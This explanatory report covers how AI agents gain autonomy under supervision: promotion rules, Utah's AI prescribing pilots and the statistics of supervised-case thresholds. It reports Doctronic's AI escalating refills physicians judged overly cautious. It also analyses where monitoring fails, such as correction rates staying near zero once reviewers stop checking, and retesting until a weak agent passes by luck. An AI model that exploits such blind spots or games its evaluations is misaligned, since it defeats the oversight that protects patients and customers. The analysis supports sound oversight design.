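Microsoft has built a toolkit for governing agents that enforces such limits. Its *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) reports that the toolkit fully meets 18 of the framework's 25 control requirements and partly meets the other seven. This is a self-assessment, and Microsoft says it isn't a certification. Microsoft describes the toolkit as meeting the "Senior" level, but this only means that its controls are suitable for Senior agents. An agent running on the toolkit could still have no track record.

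The toolkit has several ways to demote an agent by reducing its permissions, but no component coordinates them, so an agent could lose authority in one part of the system and keep it in another. The toolkit also doesn't keep its record of an agent's normal behaviour between sessions, which makes gradual change harder to detect.

The framework is still in use. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (June 2026) keeps the four levels. The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that the Alliance launched, has agreed to take over stewardship of the framework, while Woodruff continues to lead its development.

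### The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule

Weber and Taneja, who both work for Pheo, the company that makes the system, promote an agent one skill at a time and define four states for each skill. The retailer's agent could pay refunds for late parcels by itself while an employee still approved refunds for damaged goods.

| State | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe-only | Takes in records of people at work and produces nothing | Guides it |
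| L0, sandbox | Drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Prepares outputs for real use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| L2, autonomous | Does the work under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

A skill leaves the first state when a person authorises it after a set number of observed sessions. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, ρ, over a window of consecutive outputs:

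ρ = outputs that a person had to correct / all outputs in the window

The skill moves up if it meets these conditions:

- ρ is lower in the latest window than it was three windows earlier.
- ρ in the latest window is no higher than a set limit.
- If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs reach an acceptable score.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

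Suppose each window covers 100 refunds and the limit is 5%. If employees correct 12, 9, 7 and then 4 refunds in successive windows, the skill meets the correction-rate requirement, because 4% is below both the first window's 12% and the 5% limit. A manager can then approve the promotion if the scorer's results are also good enough.

The first condition suits a learner but can block an agent that starts out good. An agent that needs no corrections in any window can never be promoted, because its rate can't fall below zero. An agent with a steady error rate of 2% would meet the condition only by luck, on about 40% of checks with windows of this size, although it makes half as many mistakes as the agent in the example. A frozen agent, whose configuration stays the same, would generally face this problem. An organisation could avoid it by waiving the first condition when the rate has been low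 in every window.

Moving from L1 to L2 is a bigger jump than it looks, because a person approves every output at L1 but sees only the exceptions at L2. The network-operations scheme in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* puts a level between them at which the agent acts and people review afterwards. Without that level, the organisation has no period in which the agent works alone but people still check everything it did.

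This gap also weakens demotion. The system automatically demotes a skill when ρ or a measure of how unfamiliar the inputs are rises above a limit, and the skill must then meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. But ρ measures how often people correct the agent, and at L2 people rarely look at ordinary outputs. If the agent started paying the wrong sum on routine refunds, ρ could stay near zero because nobody was checking them. Only the automatic scorer and the measure of unfamiliarity could then detect the problem, unless the organisation kept reviewing a sample.

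To detect inattentive reviewers, Weber and Taneja recommend periodic "seeded checks", which plant known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. But the formula for promotion doesn't use the results, so a skill could still qualify if its reviewer missed every planted error, unless the person who authorises the promotion asks about the results.

### Learning from corrections and the pilot

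When a person corrects an output, the Digital Apprentice stores the original and the corrected version as a pair. In the first phase, it only retrieves these pairs to steer later outputs, so a correction can take effect within hours and the organisation can reverse it. In the second phase, once enough pairs have accumulated, the organisation uses them to retrain the model. If the retrained model scores worse on the quality measures, the system rejects the update. Weber and Taneja leave the threshold for starting the second phase to future work.

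Some of the pairs come from an automatic scorer. The system can generate several candidate answers to each request, and the scorer picks the best one to show the professional. Each rejected candidate then forms a pair with the chosen answer. A human correction has a weight of 1, whereas an automatic pair had a weight of 0.35 in the pilot. With four candidates, the three automatic pairs would together weigh 1.05, so the agent could learn as much from the scorer's preferences as from its supervisor's.

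The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. One AI model wrote the answers and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including whether they were grounded in approved sources, gave a realistic next step and stayed within safe limits. When the system only retrieved passages from an expert's published material, the average score was 0.717. Picking the best of several answers raised it to 0.780, and combining answers with different strengths raised it to 0.803. After the team turned the material into structured guidance on the expert's method, the average reached 0.957.

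Weber and Taneja then moved the requests to a new topic. The average fell only to 0.930, but the score for giving a realistic next step fell to 0.770. Switching to the combining method raised that score to 0.905 and the average to 0.957. The average hid most of the decline, which supports their decision to track several qualities separately.

The scores are weak evidence of quality, however. The same judge picked the answers and graded them, so choosing the best of several would raise the average even if the judge's preferences were partly arbitrary. Weber and Taneja say the scores were given before any person checked the answers, and they report no confidence intervals or significance tests. They present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanism. The pilot tested scoring and switching between methods, not promotion, so it can't show whether a skill that met the four conditions would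 have been safe at L2.

They also acknowledge that many different methods could explain the same observed behaviour, so an agent may copy an expert's choices without having the expert's reasons. An agent that has seen only ordinary cases could pass every window and then act on the wrong reason in an unusual one.

### Comparing the rules

| Proposal | Unit of trust | Evidence | Who decides | How authority ends |
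|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gin and colleagues, extended by *SCALES-AI* | One tool on one educational task | Ratings of ability, integrity, benevolence and, in *SCALES-AI*, equity | Educators | Fresh ratings after a change or drift |
| Patil and colleagues | An educational function | Local validation and monitoring | A named owner, with formal review for high stakes | The school revises or retires the activity |
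| Bressman and colleagues | An AI system for named functions and patients | Examinations, a supervised pilot and yearly retesting | A licensing board, then each hospital | Probation, suspension or revocation; a hospital can deactivate it |
| Cloud Security Alliance | An agent | Time at each level, accuracy, incidents and security tests | Owners, then the security team and a risk committee | Automatic demotion after a significant incident |
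| Weber and Taneja | One skill | A falling, low correction rate and, where available, a scorer | A person who authorises each promotion | Automatic demotion when errors or unfamiliar inputs exceed a limit |

Only the licensing proposal gives the first decision to someone outside the organisation that wants to use the AI. In the Alliance's framework, everyone who signs off on a promotion could work for the company that saves money from it. England tried to remove this kind of conflict by having apprentices assessed independently.

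A threshold is testable if two people with the same record would have to agree on whether the agent passed. The Alliance's scheme, which has the most obvious job titles, is one of the more testable by this standard. It states its 95% and 99% figures and its minimum periods explicitly, but an organisation has to define "accuracy" and "critical incident" before it can apply them. Weber and Taneja define their measure better than the Alliance does, but apart from the three-window comparison they give their limits as symbols rather than numbers, so two retailers could adopt the same rule and set limits of 1% and 10%.

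Other schemes set precise rules without using job titles. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a design in which an agent must score five points above a level's floor to enter that level, and loses it if its score falls to the floor. If the floor were 70, the agent would enter at 75 and drop out at 70, so small changes in its score wouldn't move it back and forth. The rule is only as good as the checks that produce the score.

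*Soei* ties each level for a coding agent to results on a set of reference tests. Every claim about the agent's work must be verified or explicitly flagged before the agent can hand back that work without step-by-step approval. People then review only the unverified or contested claims. This comes closest to testing whether an agent asks for help, but the organisation still has to choose a target for one of the error measures.

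At the other extreme, *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes three levels for clinical systems: monitoring, recommending and limited direct action. It proposes basing trust on measurement, but the last step requires "convincing confirmation of safe and stable behavior", which a hospital could interpret almost as it liked.

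The schemes with numbers also take little account of the harm a mistake could do. The Alliance asks for the same 95% whether a Junior agent orders stationery or changes a company's servers. Patil and colleagues rank their levels by harm but give no numbers. A retailer could combine these approaches by allowing fewer errors on $500 refunds than on $5 ones.

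## How is Utah staging the withdrawal of physician review from AI prescribing?

Utah is testing the licensing proposals' approach on real patients. In October 2025 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a telehealth company, use AI to renew prescriptions. Physicians approve every renewal at first and later check only a sample. The state publishes its agreements and some of the results, so outsiders can follow much of the process.

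Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the scheme. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency that regulates the field agrees, and can extend the term twice. The aim is to learn whether the rule should change. In this case, the rule reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

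### How a renewal works

Doctronic's AI can continue a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician, which Doctronic calls escalation.

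Escalation corresponds to a resident phoning the supervisor. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see when a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

### The three phases and the meaning of 250

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the phases in part 3C of Schedule B. The parties had signed the agreement by 24 October 2025, despite its title.

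| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after the fact |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, escalated cases each quarter and overall performance each year |

So Doctronic would move from prior review to after-the-fact review and then to sampled review, whereas the Digital Apprentice skips the middle step.

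The signed agreement counted patients toward the review threshold, whatever drugs they took, and it requires physicians to review every decision in phase two. Three published accounts differ from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, after which the AI would handle that class by itself. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, gives the same threshold, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes physicians sampling 10% of cases in phase two.

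The threshold has since changed to roughly the one reported in the press. The Office now lets each medication group advance separately once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group, though it must still approve the move. The Office describes the old trigger as 250 prescriptions in total, which isn't quite what the agreement specified. The difference matters because one patient may renew several drugs. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second prescription.

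The new rule is closer to medical entrustment, since a good record with eye drops no longer counts toward authority over heart drugs. It probably also requires much more supervised work. The Office doesn't define a medication group, but the agreement lists drugs in at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and women's health. If each class is a group, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reached phase two.

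A class can still mix drugs with very different risks. The list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding, so 250 renewals, mostly for aspirin, could move both drugs to the next stage.

### Pass marks

The Doctronic agreement lists what the company must measure, including the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no figures for these benchmarks. The Office writes that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before review loosens, and that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". But for Doctronic, the only published number is the count of cases, and the rest depends on the Office's judgement.

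The state was more exact in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric maintenance drugs such as antidepressants. Physicians review Legion's first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires an agreement rate above 98% for the first group and above 99% for the second, which allows at most four disagreements in the first and nine in the second. These thresholds are testable, though how much confidence such small numbers justify is a statistical question.

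### The first five months

Utah published Doctronic's first results in May 2026, while the pilot was still in phase one. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

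Applied to 100 requests, these percentages come to roughly the following:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| The AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and the second accepted it | 4 |
| The AI recommended renewal and neither physician accepted it on the information available | 2 |
| The AI escalated and the physician agreed | 19 |
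| The AI escalated and the physician found it overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure favors the AI because only disputed cases went to a second physician, whose review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved cases and questioned 9% of them, the same share that the first physicians questioned overall, only about 83% of the AI's recommendations would have satisfied both.

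The second physicians overturned about two-thirds of the first physicians' objections, so physicians often disagreed about when to ask for more information. Surgeons who rated the same recorded operations also differed widely. The 91% therefore reflects the reviewers as well as the AI. To interpret it, the state would need to know how often two physicians agree when they review the same requests independently.

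The physicians also based their decisions on what the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a recent fainting spell, the reviewer might not know to object. The agreement requires reviewers to evaluate the accuracy of the AI's history-taking, but they can hardly do that from the AI's own notes.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, which also weakens the results, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the Office has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, so readers can't estimate how much chance may have affected the percentages.

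Before the pilot, Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The lower 91% figure shows why Bergman wants local testing, though it doesn't refute the company's result, because urgent care and prescription renewal are different tasks. Neither the 91% nor the 97% would meet Legion's 98% standard if the state calculated agreement in the same way.

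The early safety record is good. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic scored cases where its AI and its clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to ordinary users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

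However, a physician approved each of these renewals before the patient got the drug, so physicians deserve some of the credit for the good record, as they do when they supervise a resident.

### Tuning the system to escalate less

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals because the escalations have been overly cautious. But TechTarget quotes the Office as saying that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome".

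In about nine of every 100 requests, the AI asked for help that the physician thought unnecessary, and in six or seven it didn't ask when the first physician would have wanted more information. Loosening the system so that it asks less often would probably make it miss more of those cases, unless it also got better at telling the cases apart. The retuned system would also differ somewhat from the one the physicians checked.

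The Office writes that under its agreements a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. This is hard to accept for Doctronic, which charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and uses its own physicians for escalated cases. Doctronic saves its physicians' time whenever its AI escalates fewer cases.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. It wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its medical objection was that every renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient, because a clinician may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects and new drug interactions. A patient who keeps renewing without being reassessed may spend months or years on outdated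 treatment.

The next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials declined to suspend the pilot. In their view, it already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI has to make a full assessment in every phase. They also promised the Board access to the pilot's data and a part in reviewing later proposals.

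The state's reply answers the Board's objection only for phase one. The Board objected to renewals without a physician's reassessment, which can't happen while a physician approves each one but would begin in phase two. The state justified continuing the pilot by pointing to physician approval, a safeguard the pilot was designed to remove.

### Missing health records

The state's better answer compares the AI with ordinary care. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed out that covering doctors often work through queues of renewal requests with limited review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. A fair test would compare the AI with these practices rather than with the careful reassessment the Board describes.

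But the Office also concedes in the memo that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Surescripts records which drugs a patient has received but leaves out most of what a full health record contains, such as recent kidney tests, blood pressure readings or a note that a specialist planned to stop the drug. The Office accepts that this missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

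It considered three options:

- Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free video appointment.
- Doctronic would recommend one of these steps, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- Doctronic would carry on as before.

The Office recommended the second, because a strict requirement would shut out patients without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list evidently still included drugs for which the missing records matter, since the same memo proposed a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and current laboratory values for those on three drugs that prevent blood clots.

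The memo also proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The Office later confirmed that it had dropped flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine. Its published list of contract changes doesn't include the blood tests, though Doctronic may have adopted them without an amendment.

### Accountability and scope creep

Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient, according to TechTarget's summary of her commentary. The Office found a similar problem in the company's terms of service, which said Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Utah now bars participating companies from broadly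 disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance against AI errors.

The position of the physician named on each renewal is less clear. The Office writes that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched", but in the Doctronic agreement the licensing division promises not to pursue a physician for unprofessional conduct solely for being the named prescriber. A patient could still sue, but the named physician faces less professional risk than one who wrote the prescription, and so has less reason to watch the system closely.

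Mello also warns of scope creep. Once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at first. The agreement partly guards against this by barring Doctronic from using the waiver for services outside its proposal and by requiring written approval from the Office's director for any amendment. Pavelle hopes to add GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, so the director will probably have to decide whether to approve an amendment.

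The proposal in the agreement includes regular updates to the AI's safety settings and the use of patients' outcomes in training, but no rule that an update sends the system back to phase one. The agreement also lacks the automatic demotion in the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme. If the rate of disagreement rose in phase three, the Office could demand a plan or end the pilot, but only if someone noticed the rise and decided to act.

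### Nolla Health and new prescriptions

Utah has since moved from renewals to first prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults in the state. The patient answers a medical questionnaire and uploads photographs of their face, which the AI uses to score the acne and choose a treatment. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the AI can prescribe eight topical medicines but no pills. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes severe acne and patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system.

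Two Utah-licensed physicians review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second group at about 500 patients, which probably includes the first 100.

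Nolla's supervised period is shorter than Doctronic's, although its AI has the harder task. Nolla's AI has to diagnose the patient and choose the drug, whereas Doctronic's renews a treatment that a clinician chose. The Office recognises that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one. The stronger argument for the shorter period is that Nolla's errors do less harm. Its chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A weekly check would usually catch a badly chosen cream before it did much harm, but might come too late for a patient who should have stopped taking a blood thinner.

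NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports Nolla's claim that its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. At 96% agreement in the pilot, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, which they review before patients receive them, and about 16 of the next 400, which they review after the AI issues them. The state can check the claim because Nolla must report its agreement rate. Nolla must also report adverse events within 24 hours.

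Nolla was the first company to meet the Medical Licensing Board before approval, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the prescription reviews. This oversight addresses the main weakness in Doctronic's figures, at least if the physician sees the cases and not only the company's summary. The Office now also sends new proposals to outside evaluators for clinical and technical vetting.

Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he would like to extend treatment to patients as young as 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. Prescribing birth control would be a bigger step than the first prescriptions for acne, because a mistake could lead to an unwanted pregnancy or, with some pills, a blood clot.

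### Where the pilots stand

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the partnership began, and the state has not announced a move to phase two. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October 2026 unless the Office extended it, and the Office must decide extensions case by case. Nolla started with its first 100 patients in October.

Utah has approved two further pilots, according to HealthDay. August AI would renew medicines for people with long-term conditions. Expect Fitness would offer virtual pelvic floor therapy to women. Its AI would handle only assessments, symptom screening, conservative exercises and related care management. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

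## How many supervised cases are enough to justify a promotion?

Utah loosens its review of AI prescribing after 100 patients or 250 prescriptions, and the Cloud Security Alliance promotes a Junior agent once people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to relax approval requirements based on performance data but doesn't specify how much. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces a similar 95% threshold to one practitioner's article and notes that the number was stated, not measured.

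We can calculate what a given number of supervised cases proves, at least if we assume that the agent doesn't change, that it fails at a constant but unknown rate, that one case doesn't affect the next, and that reviewers notice every failure.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose employees have reviewed *n* of an agent's refunds and found no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong would have a clean record after 100 refunds about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out a 2% failure rate. An agent that gets 5% wrong would have one only 0.6% of the time.

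The usual convention is to rule out every failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound, and it solves this equation:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong refunds a month at that rate, out of 2,000 |
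|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 518 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

So ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this formula to criticise the common rule of promoting a coding agent after ten clean approvals. The formula gives 25.9%, the highest failure rate that ten clean approvals can't exclude. Taneja and Weber stress that this isn't the probability that the eleventh action fails, which would be 1 in 12 if every failure rate had seemed equally likely beforehand.

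Drug-safety researchers have long used the same rule. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients given a painkiller, because if none had liver problems, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. A retailer that counts complaints as failures has a similar problem, because some customers complain however well someone handles their refund. It would need to compare the agent's complaint rate with its employees' rate.

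A clean record also depends on how hard people looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking about this first when a study reports no harm. If reviewers notice only half of the agent's failures, the bound doubles, and 250 clean refunds rule out only rates above about 2.4%. Weber and Taneja's seeded checks could correct for this, since the share of planted errors that reviewers catch estimates the share of real errors they catch, though planted errors may be easier to spot.

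A record is also weaker when its cases resemble one another. If 60 of the 100 refunds are for the same recalled toaster, the record is weak evidence that the agent can handle other refunds. Taneja and Weber therefore treat their numbers as minimums.

### A pass mark of 95 in 100

Most agents fail occasionally, so organisations often set a pass mark instead of requiring a perfect record. Suppose the retailer promotes its agent if it gets at least 95 of 100 refunds right. If the agent scores exactly 95, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98% (the 95% confidence interval).

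The agent passes if it fails five times or fewer, so its chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of zero to five failures:

P(pass) = Σ C(100, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 0 to 5

C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 100 refunds fail.

| True success rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 26% |
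| 92% | 18% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 99% |
| 98% | 98% | Almost 100% |

An agent that is right exactly 95% of the time meets the standard but fails this test 38% of the time. More worryingly, an agent that is right only 92% of the time passes almost one time in five.

To be 95% confident that the true success rate is above 95%, the retailer could allow only one failure in 100. But an agent that is right 98% of the time would pass that test only 40% of the time, so the stricter mark would reject most good agents. More cases solve both problems. With 500 refunds, the retailer could allow 16 failures. An agent at 95% would then pass less than 5% of the time, and an agent at 98% about 97% of the time.

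The more failures a test allows, the more cases it needs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software trained by trial and error, calculates how many runs it takes to show a failure rate below 5%. At 90% confidence, it takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. At 95% confidence, the numbers are 59, 93 and 124.

The same arithmetic applies to the 98% standard that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set for Legion Health, which allows four disagreements in the first 250 requests. A tool that just passes could have a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%. So the state can be fairly confident that physicians would agree with such a tool at least 96% of the time, but not at least 98%.

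### Repeated attempts

The last column of the table of pass rates shows the effect of retesting an agent until it passes. An agent at 90% has a 6% chance of passing one test, but a 26% chance of passing at least one of five. The retailer may not think of these as repeated attempts, since an engineer might reword the agent's instructions after each failed test. But if the rewording doesn't affect the agent's work, each new test gives it another chance to pass by luck.

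Rules that require a run of clean cases have the same flaw. Taneja and Weber require 59 consecutive clean approvals for actions where the operator tolerates a 5% failure rate, and 149 where the operator tolerates 2%. The count returns to zero whenever a person rejects an action. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would need 392 approvals on average to complete a run of 59, and they present this as the burden of the rule.

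But by the same calculation, every agent eventually qualifies, whether or not it is good enough. At 2,000 refunds a month, the agent with the 5% failure rate would qualify after about six days. An agent that failed 10% of the time would need about 5,000 approvals, or two and a half months. An agent with a 1% failure rate would need only about 80, so the rule does favour better agents. However, the 95% confidence applies only to the first 59 cases.

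One remedy is to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and divide the 5% risk of a wrong promotion among them. With five attempts, each gets 1%, and the agent must complete 90 cases, rather than 59, without a failure.

The problem also arises when an organisation tests many versions at once and keeps the best. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) study a system in which one AI component writes an answer and another scores it, and the first tries again if the score is too low. The organisation chooses the passing score and the number of tries allowed. It releases passing answers without review and sends the rest to experts. Lowering the passing score or allowing more tries releases more answers, but Cho and Sun prove that the error rate among them can rise or fall. Experts therefore have to check the answers that each setting would release.

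For each setting, Cho and Sun calculate how likely a system with an unacceptable error rate would be to make as few errors as they observed. They then require stronger evidence to account for the number of settings tested. In their case study on questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as experts checked more answers. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.20%, well below the 5% limit. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either broke the limit or released at most 1.30% of answers. The method's caution also meant that about three-quarters of the questions still went to people.

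*READY or Not* (2026) chooses the settings on one set of cases, aiming five percentage points above the target, then freezes them and tests them on 375 separate cases. The system passes if the lower end of its confidence interval reaches the target. This works for a retailer that has enough cases to set some aside, as long as it doesn't retest on the same 375 cases after a failure.

*READY or Not* has to assume how accurately human reviewers judge the cases sent to them. Varying the assumed accuracy from 80% to 100% had more effect than the agents' ability on which reliability targets were achievable. An organisation that guesses its reviewers' accuracy could therefore pick a figure that gives the answer it wants.

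### Pooling different types of case

A clean record on 250 refunds limits how high the average failure rate could be across the mix of refunds the agent handled, but the limit for any one type is much looser. If the 250 cases are split equally among ten types, a clean record on the 25 cases of one type still allows a failure rate of up to 11.3% for that type. For a type with only five cases, the limit is 45%.

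A pass mark can hide a serious weakness in one type of case. Suppose 10 of the 250 refunds are for damaged goods, and the agent gets one in five of those wrong on average but never fails on the other 240. It would have about a 97% chance of making four errors or fewer, which would put its success rate above 98%. The retailer might then promote it for damaged goods because of its record with late parcels.

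*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* had this problem with an AI that helps pharmacists check prescriptions. Its sample of 213 prescriptions was set by an administrative rule rather than a calculation. Only five involved duplicated treatments and 11 involved unsuitable doses, so the researchers call their results for those errors exploratory. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups such as age groups. Utah could apply it separately to aspirin and apixaban.

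Testing each type of case separately takes many more cases than testing the mixture. To rule out a 5% failure rate, the retailer needs 59 clean cases for the mixture but 590 to test ten types separately. If it also wants to be 95% confident that all ten conclusions are right, it needs 104 for each type, or 1,040 in total. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) finds the same pattern for a more general class of tests. In a simplified case with *J* equally common types, separate guarantees take roughly *J* times as many cases as a single guarantee.

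Hait advises deciding which guarantee is necessary before collecting the data. A single pooled guarantee is enough if the retailer cares only about total losses and the mixture of refunds won't change. But if damaged goods rise from 4% of refunds to 20% after Christmas, that guarantee no longer applies. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) takes the narrower approach and gives each agent a separate reliability level for each task, based on a small batch of answers that a person confirms or rejects. This fits the idea of promoting an agent for a named task, although someone still has to decide whether refunds are one task or several.

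### Rare, severe errors

A pass mark counts every failure equally, so paying $5,000 to a fraudster lowers the agent's score no more than misspelling a customer's name. Severe errors need a separate, much lower limit. To rule out a severe error rate above 1 in 10,000 refunds, the retailer needs about 30,000 cases without a severe error, or 15 months of refunds.

Ordinary cases are also a slow way to find such errors, because few of them give the agent a chance to make one. Suppose one refund request in 500 is an attempted fraud. A clean record on 3,000 requests would include only about six attempts, so the agent could still fall for up to 39% of fraud attempts. The retailer's staff could instead invent 300 fraudulent requests and test the agent on them in a few days, whereas ordinary refunds might take years to include that many. If the agent refuses them all, the bound falls to about 1% of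 fraud attempts, or one successful fraud in 50,000 ordinary requests.

This calculation assumes that the invented frauds are at least as hard to spot as real ones and that fraud doesn't become more common. Neither is certain, because criminals will look for the weaknesses the staff missed. The retailer also shouldn't combine the invented and ordinary cases into an overall success rate, since the result would depend on how many of each it happened to include.

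Criminals can also try again after failing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-step task, but the mathematics would also fit a fraudster who has to get past several of the agent's checks. Suppose there are four steps, and all ten test attempts at each step fail. The tester wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, that claim holds for at least 169 attempts by the attacker. If the attacker keeps their progress after a failure, it holds for only 10. A refund agent that remembers from an earlier chat that a customer has "proved" their identity would be closer to the second situation.

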